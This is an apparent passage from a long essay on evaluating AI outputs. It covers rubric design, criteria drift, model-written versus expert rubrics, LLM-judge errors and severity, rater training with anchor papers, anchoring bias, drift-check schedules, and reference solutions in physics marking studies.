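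The table also helps with choosing the size of a penalty. With a weight of −4, an answer that does everything right but commits the fault scores higher than one that meets only the most important item and has no fault. A writer who thinks that ranking is wrong needs a penalty larger than 5. Ranking every faulty answer below every clean one, even a blank one, would take a penalty larger than 10, the total weight of the desired items. In that case, it is simpler to say that any answer with the fault fails.

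Changing a rubric's weights doesn't help with faults the rubric doesn't list. In Farrow and colleagues' example, a hundredfold overdose left an answer's score unchanged because the rubric didn't list that fault.

### Criteria change as people grade

People usually revise a draft rubric after trying it on new answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this effect criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They built a tool that suggests criteria for checking a language model's outputs and asks the user to grade some of those outputs, and they studied nine practitioners who used it. The participants needed criteria in order to grade, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs a person had seen, which would make it hard to write a complete rubric in advance.

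RubricBench follows what looks like the opposite rule. Its annotators drafted criteria from the user's request alone, without seeing the answers. Zhang and colleagues wanted to prevent annotators from picking a favourite answer and then writing criteria that describe it. Such a rubric would match its writer's preferences perfectly but provide no information.

Both worries seem justified to me. The usual remedy is to use one set of answers to shape the rubric and another to test it. Writers can look at the first set and revise the criteria as often as they like, then freeze the rubric and apply it to the second set, which they have never seen. RubricBench includes a version of this test. Two annotators independently draft each rubric, and a senior reviewer merges the drafts, keeping only the criteria both annotators agree on. The team then removes overlaps and contradictions and spot-checks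 the rubric against held-back answers.

Every new criterion means grading the earlier answers again, so it takes less work to find new criteria early, by grading in small batches until a new batch leads to no new criteria. Developers who train a model against a rubric can't rely on this stopping point, because the model's answers keep changing.

### Rubrics written by experts and by models

Rubrics take experts a lot of work to write. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* that the effort of writing one for each paper limits the size of benchmarks such as PaperBench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research. Having a language model write the criteria would remove most of that work.

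RubricBench tests how much this lowers quality. A judge sees two answers and chooses the better one, and its choice is correct if it matches the one people preferred. Random guessing would score 50%. Zhang and colleagues tested each judge with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
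| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The weakest judge with a human-written rubric did better than the strongest judge with a rubric it wrote itself. Most judges did only slightly better when they wrote a rubric first than when they had none.

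Perhaps the judges were simply bad at applying rubrics that were perfectly good. To check, Zhang and colleagues gave 100 of the cases to two experienced human annotators. They were right 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics generated by Gemini. The LLM judge fell from 83% to 54% on the same change. So the generated rubrics misled people about as much as they misled the model. (The study has no figure for people working without any rubric. They might have beaten 61% by ignoring the list and using their own judgment, which would make the generated rubrics worse than useless to them, but nobody measured it.)

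The examples suggest what goes wrong with generated rubrics. For the savings question, the generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured the answer that made up an interest rate. Another user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric rewarded an answer for saying so and handling a stated subset. The generated rubric required the code to cover every case and to use a particular software library, which the user had never mentioned. It failed the candid answer as incomplete and passed one that falsely claimed to cover everything.

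Accuracy fell most on safety cases when the model wrote its own criteria. With one method of writing rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash judged 25.3% of these cases correctly using its own criteria and 91.3% using human-written ones. With its own criteria, then, it usually picked the worse answer. A rubric built from the wording of a request gives points for complying, even when the model should refuse.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists item by item. Five ways of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call the share of unmatched items a hallucination rate, which is too harsh, because their matching was strict and a sensible item could be missing from a short human list. When another model rated how necessary each criterion was, it put 17.9% of the generated ones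 in the bottom category, which is more than the 10.1% of human ones but far less than the share that went unmatched.

I suspect the missing criteria are the larger problem. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen criteria from each human rubric, but only 58.0% with a full rubric it wrote itself. Generating more rubrics per case, or asking the model to refine its draft, did not help. The generation method that recovered the most human criteria started from broad headings chosen by people.

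The 27-point gap probably overstates the difference on everyday work, since Zhang and colleagues selected cases that fool judges who go by appearances. Newer models may also write better rubrics than the ones tested. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and Chen (2026) also argue for expert rubrics, for complex instructions and business tasks, but their evidence is less independent because they work for Surge AI, which sells expert annotation. *Learning to judge* (2026) found that models reliably produce sensible criteria for the task at hand, but that their scoring with those criteria became less reliable where the work depended on facts.

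Meta has tried a compromise that has models write the rubrics and uses expert work to constrain them. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes this research, which Meta published in September 2026. According to the report, the researchers removed a section from a published computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. LLM judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the models involved. When judged on criteria that GPT-5.6 had generated for the task, the replacement scored higher every time. Those rubrics tended to reward breadth and penalise experts for deliberate omissions, much as checklists in clinical examinations once penalised experienced physicians.

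The researchers then revised the instructions for generating rubrics until the expert originals scored higher. They used 52 examples, taken from eight papers for revising the instructions and five others for checking them. On those five, the experts' average lead rose from −4.2 points to +2.76 over seven rounds, turning positive in the fourth.

This follows the drafting procedure closely, but it makes the questionable assumption that a section is strong because an expert wrote it. Revision could therefore make the rubric reward signs of human authorship that have little to do with quality. Human readers could settle whether this happens, but the human evidence consists of 38 judgments, 18 of them by researchers about sections of their own papers. These readers compared a model trained on the new rubrics with the same model before training and preferred the trained one 35 times to 3. That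 is encouraging about the training, but it doesn't test whether readers prefer the expert originals by a margin close to the one the rubrics now give them.

For now, it makes sense to have a model draft the criteria and an expert edit them. Generated lists mostly fail by leaving things out, so an expert helps more by checking what a good answer needs that the request doesn't mention, and whether the request can be met at all, than by polishing the items already there.

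### Errors in applying sound criteria

Even with human-written rubrics, most judges in RubricBench scored no higher than about 85%. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that an answer failed this requirement but still chose it because it explained the problem better. In another, the rubric asked for a screenplay with a real quarterback from the National Football League. Neither answer named one, so the judge chose the answer that met more of the remaining items. To prevent this, a program can add up the judge's verdicts on each item and fail any answer that misses an essential one.

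LLM judges can also get individual verdicts wrong. Peng and colleagues compared 18 judges with 2,458 verdicts labeled by people, each on whether a research report or a coding agent's record met one criterion. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on criteria the work met and on criteria it didn't, so guessing scores 50. The best judge on research reports scored 94.7, and the best on coding records scored 89.4. Human annotators averaged 94.5 and 90.5 against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as people.

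But a few errors can matter a lot, as the four changed verdicts did in the chest-pain case. A judge that is right on 90% of criteria will get two or three of that rubric's 25 wrong.

Peng and colleagues found that judges made two main kinds of mistake. Judges gave full credit for work that only partly met a criterion, and they added requirements that the criterion didn't contain, such as specific wording. In a simplified example of the first mistake, a coding assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal passwords and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant refused but cited the rule. The judge still marked the assistant as having avoided quoting its hidden instructions, because it had kept the key secret.

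Peng and colleagues had already removed criteria that combined several independent conditions, so the judges were giving credit for partial success even on criteria that test one thing. Compound criteria are likely to fare worse because a response can partly meet them in more ways, but this study can't show how much worse.

Telling a judge to be strict does not reliably improve its judging. On coding records, an instruction to count a criterion as met only if the work satisfied it explicitly and completely improved Qwen3.5-27B's judging by 11.8 points but worsened that of Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge, by 9.2. The wording has to suit the judge, and only a test on labelled work can show whether it does.

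A judge's verdict on one criterion also depends on the other criteria it is given. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared judging criteria one at a time with judging them all in a single pass, using medical answers from HealthBench. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, about one verdict in nine differed between the two methods, and only 36% of answers received the same verdict on every criterion. Random variation can't explain this, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated an evaluation. Changing the order of the criteria can also change a verdict.

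An inconsistency does not show which verdict was correct. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with reference labels and found that judging one criterion at a time was more accurate than judging the whole list together. When judges gave reasons before the verdict, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2 one at a time and 70.4 on the whole list, and a smaller Qwen model scored 77.4 and 69.9. Giving reasons raised scores by 7 to 9 points under either method.

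The design of this comparison favours judging criteria one at a time, however. Pan and colleagues built the test only from criteria on which four LLM judges had disagreed when grading whole lists, and they took the labels from models that considered each criterion separately. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary criteria. Peng and colleagues, whose labels came from people, found that grouping criteria had small and mixed effects when judges graded research reports. On coding records, which were about seven times as long, every judge they tested did worse with four or five criteria at a time, often by more than ten points.

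So grouping criteria into one request is a reasonable way to save money on short work, but not on long records. It may also save less than it seems to. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, report that sending each criterion separately raises the cost far less than it raises the number of requests.

### Why agreement among judges is a weak test

Collecting human verdicts is slow. One alternative is to check whether several LLM judges agree when they use the rubric. If they disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, and a rewrite might fix it without any human labels.

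Han and Kim tested this in October 2026. Their five judges first gave a verdict on every criterion for a small set of development items. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five, then rewrote the criteria the judges had disagreed about most, using the disputed items and the judges' reasons. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of the other criteria, chosen at random.

On news summaries, the targeted rewrites made the judges agree more with one another but not detectably more with human experts. Agreement among the judges was 0.074 higher on Krippendorff's alpha than with the random rewrites, so the gain came from choosing the disputed criteria. On all three datasets, the judges were further from people's judgments after the targeted rewrites than after the random ones, though each difference was small enough to be chance.

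Suppose a criterion asks whether a summary "covers the important points", and judges disagree about what is important. A model rewrites it as "mentions at least three facts from the article". Now every judge gives the same verdict, but the experts had meant the one fact that made the article news, and a summary can pass by mentioning three others. The model removed the ambiguity by choosing a reading that is easy to apply, without any information about which reading was right.

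LLM judges can also share an interpretation from the start. Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with Jev, a cheaper classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. On essays by learners of English, agreement averaged 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and human raters. On ratings of chatbot replies, the figures were 0.66 and 0.31. When Jev made an error with high confidence, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If the errors had been independent, they would have matched about half the time.

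Problems with the human labels could explain some of this. On one set of dialogue ratings, a human rater agreed with the other raters slightly less than the judges agreed with the labels. That explanation doesn't work for the essays, where agreement among human raters reached 0.50. The judges mostly placed essays at lower levels than the raters did, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the rubric didn't state.

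Peng and colleagues seem to find the opposite, stressing that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. But these judges made so few errors that independent errors would overlap by only about 4% and 7%, if overlap means the number of errors two judges both made divided by the number that either made. The judges therefore made different mistakes most of the time but still shared far more than chance would produce. A majority vote can correct one judge's mistake, but not a misreading that most of the judges share.

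A rubric should therefore be tested against expert judgments, on answers that were not used to write it. Experts can give their own verdict on each criterion, which shows whether the judge applies the wording as they would. They should also say which of two answers is better overall before they see the rubric, as in RubricBench. If the rubric's total score repeatedly favours the wrong answer, the rubric may be missing a criterion, even when every individual verdict is correct. With a hundred comparisons, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to identify a rubric as bad as the generated ones in RubricBench, but not nearly enough to detect a two-point improvement from a change of wording.

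## Calibrating evaluators with anchor papers and training

Even with a well-tested rubric, evaluators must decide where one score ends and the next begins. If a 4 means "clear, with minor errors" and a 3 means "mostly clear, with some errors", two careful people can notice the same errors in an essay and still score it differently. The Swedish teachers who saw the same strengths in four children's writing but disagreed on the grades had roughly this problem. Anchor papers address this problem by giving evaluators examples of real work at each score.

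### How writing examinations prepare raters

The National Writing Project, an American network that trains writing teachers, had scored more than 40,000 pieces of student writing by 2012. Its raters give each piece an overall score from 1 to 6 and score six qualities, such as structure and diction, on the same scale. Bang (2013), in *Reliability of National Writing Project's Analytic Writing Continuum Assessment System*, describes how the project prepares its raters.

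Each year, a team of experts reviews sets of sample papers for four age groups. Some of these papers are anchors, and others are for practice. At the scoring event, raters study the rubric and the anchors, score the practice papers and discuss written commentaries on them. They must reach a set standard before they score real papers. The US national assessment of school pupils works in much the same way. According to NCES, the federal agency for education statistics, each scorer's training packet contains a scoring guide, anchor papers, practice sets and qualifying sets.

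Supervision continues once scoring starts. Experienced raters lead each table and correct colleagues who stray, and everyone recalibrates after meals and overnight breaks. A second rater scores about 15% of the papers. If the two scores are more than a point apart, the leader of the room reads the paper and decides. The project also keeps 498 papers from its first three events, and two raters scored each of them again every year from 2008 to 2011. Because these papers never change, a rise or fall in their average score means that the raters have changed. (The "seeds" in English examinations do a similar job within one marking season.)

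Bang reports that raters agreed about 90% of the time, but this counts scores one point apart as agreement. Suppose raters give 10% of papers a 2, 40% a 3, 40% a 4 and 10% a 5. Two raters who assigned scores at random in those proportions would still be within a point of each other 82% of the time. The 498 papers are also easier than average to agree on, because the project chose them from papers that two raters had already scored similarly. They are therefore useful for detecting change, but they are a poor guide to how raters handle a puzzling paper.

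### Severity, central tendency and halo

Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower marks than the reference, as the harsh marker of the five essays did, and leniency is the opposite. A fixed correction to the rater's marks can offset either.

A rater with central tendency avoids both ends of the scale. If experts score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, such a rater might give them 3, 3, 4 and 4. This makes flaws harder to find, because the weakest answer now looks average and ties with a better one, and no correction to the scores can separate the two.

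A halo effect occurs when an impression of one quality affects the marks for others. A fluent report with invented sources might get 5 for style and 4 for sourcing, so the separate criteria no longer reveal the problem. The effect can also lower marks, and a scoring guide from the State of Oregon tells raters to look past distracting errors in spelling or sentence flow to see a student's ideas.

Any of these tendencies can change over a day or a year, which is called drift.

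Good marking can also produce these patterns. Similar marks on every criterion may mean that the writer is good at everything, and a run of low marks may mean that the work is poor. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, Raczynski (2014) therefore treats the patterns as indirect evidence and prefers to measure accuracy, or how closely a rater's scores match those of experts. Researchers on rater training learned that this distinction matters from an early failure.

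### What training achieves

The first courses taught raters to recognise and avoid leniency, halo and central tendency. In a 1980 experiment described by Raczynski, Bernardin and Pence randomly assigned 72 undergraduates to this "rater error training", to an early form of training with examples, or to no training. The students then rated two instructors. Those who had learned about errors showed less leniency and halo, but they were significantly less accurate than the students with no training. They had apparently learned what a respectable set of marks looks like and adjusted their own to match.

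Frame-of-reference training replaced this approach. It gives raters a shared idea of what each level of performance looks like. Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, describe a typical session of about 45 minutes, in which people learn to rate managers in role-play exercises:

1. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality and the descriptions of its score levels, with examples of behaviour at different levels.
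2. The trainees watch a practice video of someone who is good at some things and poor at others, and rate it on their own.
3. The trainer writes everyone's ratings on a whiteboard, and the group discusses the differences.
4. The trainer gives the experts' score for each quality and explains the reasons for it.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, measured the benefit of rater training. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) covered 29 studies of several kinds of training, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that work with over four times as many. Both used Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by d = 0.83 in the first analysis and d = 0.50 in the second, according to *Does effectiveness in performance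 appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). If accuracy follows a bell curve, an average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters on the earlier figure and about 69% on the later one. The later figure is safer to plan with because it rests on far more evidence.

By 1994, training people to observe closely and take notes had also been found to make ratings more accurate (d = 0.77), but few studies had tested it. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues found that participants' observation improved from one test to the next regardless of the training they had received. In a before-and-after study with no untrained group, that improvement would have looked like an effect of the training.

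Most of these experiments involved people rating employees or instructors. There is less evidence on essays, and the effects look different. In a 1998 study that Raczynski summarises, Weigle had 16 raters score essays before and after training with anchor papers. They became more consistent with themselves, but some remained much harsher than others. Raczynski's own experiment randomly assigned 66 experienced raters to train either in groups or at their own pace, then compared their scores on 50 essays with those of an expert committee. He expected group discussion to help, but the cheaper self-paced method worked equally well. The experiment had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much either method helped.

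Rater training in medicine has had mixed results. *Workplace-based assessment*, a study of how doctors judge trainees, says the results are often disappointing, and suggests that courses teach the rating form but ignore the theories of good performance that raters already hold. Setnik, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching raters to see*, still say current methods work inconsistently. They argue that raters must practise recognising what a rubric refers to, first in simple clips and then in realistic recordings, because "a rubric does not do the seeing for you".

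### Better judgement or more conformity

All these gains in accuracy are gains in agreement with experts, who sometimes have little experience themselves. The reference scores for Gorman and colleagues' videos came from three graduate students with an average of three years' experience, who discussed each video until they agreed. A trainee who noticed something that all three had missed, and scored the video accordingly, would have been counted as less accurate.

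The choice of anchor papers can also change how work is ranked. In *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment*, Popp, Ryan and Thompson (2009) had raters score the same writing samples with the same rubric but two sets of anchors, one from the students' own school grade and the other from three grades. The two conditions produced different scores and a different rank order. Popp and colleagues presume that the anchors caused this, rather than a difference in severity between the groups of raters. If they are right, anchors affect what raters count as good, as well as marking positions on a shared scale.

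Some evidence suggests that trainees learn more than the experts' usual average. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains from training on Borman's differential accuracy, which measures how closely a rater's marks follow the experts' marks from one person to the next. Trainees who had learned only the average would not have improved on this measure. Gorman and colleagues pooled four studies with 471 participants and found that training helped most in identifying poor performance. This is encouraging for anyone who wants evaluators to find flaws, but the finding rests on one poor performance and one good one, which researchers had chosen because the behaviour in them was easy to see.

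So training seems to give raters the real skill of seeing what the experts see. None of these experiments tested whether it also helps them notice flaws that the experts overlooked. A rater who has learned to match a panel might well ignore a doubt that the panel didn't share.

In AI evaluation, raters should write down their reasons before they learn the agreed score, and the panel should read the reasons of those who disagreed, because the panel will sometimes be wrong. Setnik and colleagues' calibration sessions allow for this, since raters compare their reasoning with an expert's and can help write clearer guidance.

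The other precaution is to choose varied anchors. If every high-scoring anchor is long and polished and every low-scoring one is short and clumsy, evaluators may learn to reward polish. Including a plain, correct answer with a high score and an elegant, wrong one with a low score makes that mistake less likely. The anchors should also come from several models. If they all come from one, a 5 represents only the best that model can do, and the scale will stop working when a better model arrives.

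### How severe LLM judges are

By default, an LLM judge takes no qualifying test before it starts scoring. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) treated 12 LLM judges as an examination board would treat new raters. Sunkavalli pre-registered the main tests, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Each judge scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

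The AI judges' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. But on average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. The correlations don't reflect this 219-point difference between the two models.

Trained people differ much less. On four sets of English essays, the two human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient of the 11 model judges was 15% to 33%. Comparing those extremes with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but on a fairer measure the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much. These judges do not include the strongest models now available, so the offsets will be different today.

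The simplest remedy is to have people score some essays, measure the average difference between the judge's scores and theirs, and adjust the judge's later scores by that amount. If a judge averages 430 on essays that people average at 560, each of its later scores is raised by 130 points. Sunkavalli tested this on essays not used to set the correction, in an analysis added after registration. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which weights large errors more heavily, averaged across the judges.

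| Human-scored essays used | Error, in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Ten essays give most of the benefit, and thirty give nearly all of it. But more than four-fifths of the error remains, because the judge and the human markers still disagree about particular essays. Some of that disagreement may come from flaws in the human scores, which were taken from practice websites that don't document who marked the essays.

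The correction matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, the small model Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged against the human scores. After correction with 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, which is a large improvement but still an error on about one essay in four.

A single correction is also appropriate only if the judge is equally severe on all work. On two of the four English sets, judges were relatively generous to weak essays and hard on strong ones, much like human raters with central tendency. The third set did not show this pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Raczynski raises the same problem with human raters. A rater who is severe on average may still have scored a given essay correctly, and adjusting that score makes it less accurate.

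A correction for a judge's severity on one rubric can't safely be reused on another. When Sunkavalli replaced five separate criteria with one overall score for the same essays, some judges' severity changed by as much as three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores. Developers have to measure severity on the kind of work they will evaluate, with the rubric wording they will use.

Averaging repeated scores from the same judge doesn't correct severity, because the average becomes steadier but no closer to the human scores. Halo is easier to reduce. When Sunkavalli asked six judges to score each criterion in a separate request, the usual measure of halo fell by about half, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. It is unclear whether LLM judges show more halo than people. A first comparison suggested that they might, but it used different essays for the two groups. When judges and people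 scored the same essays on the same qualities, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

### Showing a judge scored examples

Developers can also put anchor papers in an LLM judge's instructions. Yeadon and colleagues tried this with physics essays from Durham University on subjects such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Each of 60 scripts contained five short essays, and five human markers had scored every script out of 100. The researchers then had five LLM judges mark the essays in three ways: with no guidance, with the human markers' scheme, and with that scheme plus five scored scripts. These examples ranged from near the bottom of the human marks to near the top, and the researchers left them out of the test.

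| | No guidance | Scheme | Scheme and scored examples | Human markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean mark | 52.4 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 66.3 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 11.0 | 9.8 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Mean absolute error of the judges' average | 13.4 | 12.9 | 3.2 | – |
| Rank correlation of the judges' average with the human average | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 | – |

The scheme alone hardly changed the marks. Adding examples brought the mean close to the human mean and cut the error to a quarter of what it had been. For comparison, two human markers differed by 6.8 marks on average. A developer who looked only at the error might conclude that the judges had become better than the human markers.

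But the judges ranked the scripts no better than before, and their ranking was close to random throughout. Their low error also means little. By a rough calculation from the spread of the human marks and the markers' lack of agreement, the average of five human marks should have a standard deviation of only about 2.9 across scripts. A marker who gave every script 66 without reading it would therefore miss the human average by about 2.3 marks, less than the judges' 3.2.

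The human markers barely agreed on how to rank the essays, so this result does not show that LLM judges cannot rank them. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between scripts, was 0.035. Averaging five such markers gives a reliability of only 5 × 0.035/(1 + 4 × 0.035), or 0.15. Even a judge that perfectly detected whatever quality the markers had in common would be expected to correlate with their average at only about 0.39, the square root of that reliability. With 55 scripts, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.26 either way, so the experiment could hardly have distinguished an excellent judge from a useless one. On physics questions with definite answers, the same judges ranked work much as people did.

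The experiment does establish that scored examples can make a judge's marks look right without any sign of better judgement. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, found something similar on a task with clear answers, in which a judge had to give the best of four responses the highest score. A model from the GPT-5.4 family succeeded 71.7% of the time. Adding one scored example to the instructions raised this to between 72.4% and 73.8%. An example from a different category of question worked about as well as one from the same category, so the judge probably learned how to use the scale and little about the task. When Lail and Markham averaged eight scores for each response, the success rate rose to 81.5% without an example and to at most 81.7% with one.

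By contrast, a single sentence about what mattered for that category of question raised success from 71.7% to 74.7%, and still added about two points after averaging. The comparison is a little unfair to anchor papers, because the model scored the example itself, without an expert agreeing the score. Still, both experiments suggest that developers should use scored examples to set the level of the marks, and criteria to help tell good work from bad.

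### Bias from earlier scores

Psychologists use "anchoring" to mean the effect of a number people have just seen on their later estimates. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 estimated that 25% of African countries belonged to the United Nations, while those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%. The number on the wheel was uninformative, whereas an anchor paper's score shows the evaluator how the scale applies to another piece of work.

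LLM judges are exposed to the harmful kind of anchoring whenever a system shows them an earlier verdict on the same work. This happens easily when a model revises its answer until a judge accepts it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. In one condition, the instructions also described the answer as a revision and included its attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from below 4, the acceptance threshold.

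Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of answers it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. The size of the earlier score may matter less than its presence. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, earlier scores from 1.0 to 3.9 had almost the same effect. The extra information also included the attempt number, so the earlier score may not explain the whole drop.

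Evaluators are also less likely to correct a mistaken verdict when they can see it. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 222 items that another model had labelled wrongly, all from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it judged them afresh, but only 11.3% when it could see the wrong label. A system that relies on a second judge to catch the first one's errors would lose about half of the corrections by showing the first verdict.

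Warnings don't reliably solve the problem. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier information prevented a loss of accuracy on other items from the same system, but didn't usefully change its scores on a summarisation task. Asking it to reason step by step increased the effect on the summary. It is safer to remove earlier scores, labels and attempt numbers before the judge sees the work. A second human marker shouldn't see the first one's mark either.

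### A schedule for rescoring anchors

A calibrated judge can change without notice. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and in every pair the newer model differed in severity. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points out of 1,000, so a developer who changed judges halfway through a project would have seen scores fall sharply even if the work hadn't changed. The provider also withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the study.

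Having the judge rescore a fixed set of papers can catch such shifts. The National Writing Project did this with its raters. Comparing the judge's new scores with its earlier ones requires no new human marks, but correcting the judge does. The number of papers needed depends on the smallest shift worth catching. If s is the standard deviation of the change in a single paper's score between two occasions, about 8 × (s/shift)² papers give an 80% chance of detecting the shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. On a ten-point scale with s = 1, catching a half-point shift takes about 32 papers. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect the four largest of five changes (45 to 133 points), but the smallest (19 points) needed about 100.

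The numbers of papers in this schedule are based on those results. The intervals are only a suggestion, and a busy or high-stakes system may need shorter ones.

| When | What to rescore | What to do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the judge starts work | 100 papers with agreed human scores | Work out the correction, separately for weak and strong work if they differ |
| Every week | 20 of the same papers | If the average has shifted, rescore all 100 before changing anything |
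| Before any change of model, instructions or rubric | All 100, with the old version and the new | Work out a new correction, and don't mix old and new scores without it |
| Every three months, or when a new kind of work appears | 30 recent papers that experts have just scored, plus the original 100 | Check that the correction still holds, and replace anchors that no longer resemble current work |

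Human raters need the same check at the start of each session and after long breaks. Because they may remember papers, their checks require a larger stock. The papers used for these checks must be different from any examples in the judge's instructions, since a judge that can read the agreed score will repeat it. Developers should also keep the papers off the public internet, where they could end up in a future model's training data.

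A weekly test with a 5% risk of false alarm will raise two or three false alarms a year, which is why the schedule requires a full rescoring before any correction. Missing a real change is harder to catch. If a new version of a judge becomes stricter about style but stops detecting invented sources, the two changes can cancel out in the average score. Someone should therefore read the papers whose scores changed most, even when the average did not.

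## Giving the evaluator a reference solution

A reference solution answers the task that the evaluator is judging, whereas a scored example shows what good work looks like on a different task. For example, a physics question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool measuring 28.0 by 8.5 metres and 1.8 metres deep. A model answers 4,198,320 newtons, in the right units and with a tidy calculation. Without a reference, the evaluator has to work out the force and remember that air also presses down on the water. With the textbook's answer of 2.8 × 10⁷ newtons, the evaluator only has to notice that one number is more than six times the other.

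A reference solution can supply knowledge that the evaluator lacks. It also lets the evaluator compare an answer with the reference instead of solving the problem, and comparing is usually easier. But a wrong reference produces wrong verdicts, and comparison is much less useful when good answers can differ from one another.

### Correct and false solutions to physics questions

The pool question comes from an experiment at Durham University by Yeadon and colleagues, who also ran the study of physics essays. All five of their LLM judges gave the pool answer full marks when they had no reference solution.

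The full set contained 1,151 questions: 350 from GCSE papers (which English pupils take at about 16), 370 from A-level papers (taken at about 18) and 431 from university textbooks. Most carried one or two marks. GPT-3.5, a much older model than the judges, had answered all of them. Three people marked each answer using the official solution, and the majority mark became the standard. The judges then marked the same answers with no solution, with the correct one and with a false one. To make the false solutions, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed each correct answer in one way, for instance by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten, and kept the layout the same.

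The table gives the average gap between a judge's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. The committee's mark is the average of the five judges' marks.

| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution | Break-even share of false solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 15% |
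| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 4% |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 19% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. If a share f of the solutions is false, the average error should be (1 − f) times the error with correct solutions plus f times the error with false ones. For the committee, that average equals the error with no solution when f = (0.127 − 0.083)/(0.316 − 0.083), or 0.19. Supplying solutions would lower the committee's average error if fewer than about one in five were false. For Grok, fewer than one in twenty-five would have to be false.

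Giving the committee the correct solution cut its error by a third, but all of the improvement came on answers that didn't deserve full marks. On the 652 answers that did, the error was 0.079 without a solution and 0.084 with one. By subtraction, the error on the other answers fell from about 0.19 to 0.08. Without a solution, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that people had marked as worthless, and with one they did so for only 2. But the number of fully correct answers that all five judges gave zero rose from 9 to 12. Many of these rejections came from matching answers too rigidly to the solution. In one, the textbook's answer was 9.4 yards and GPT-3.5 had written 9.361.

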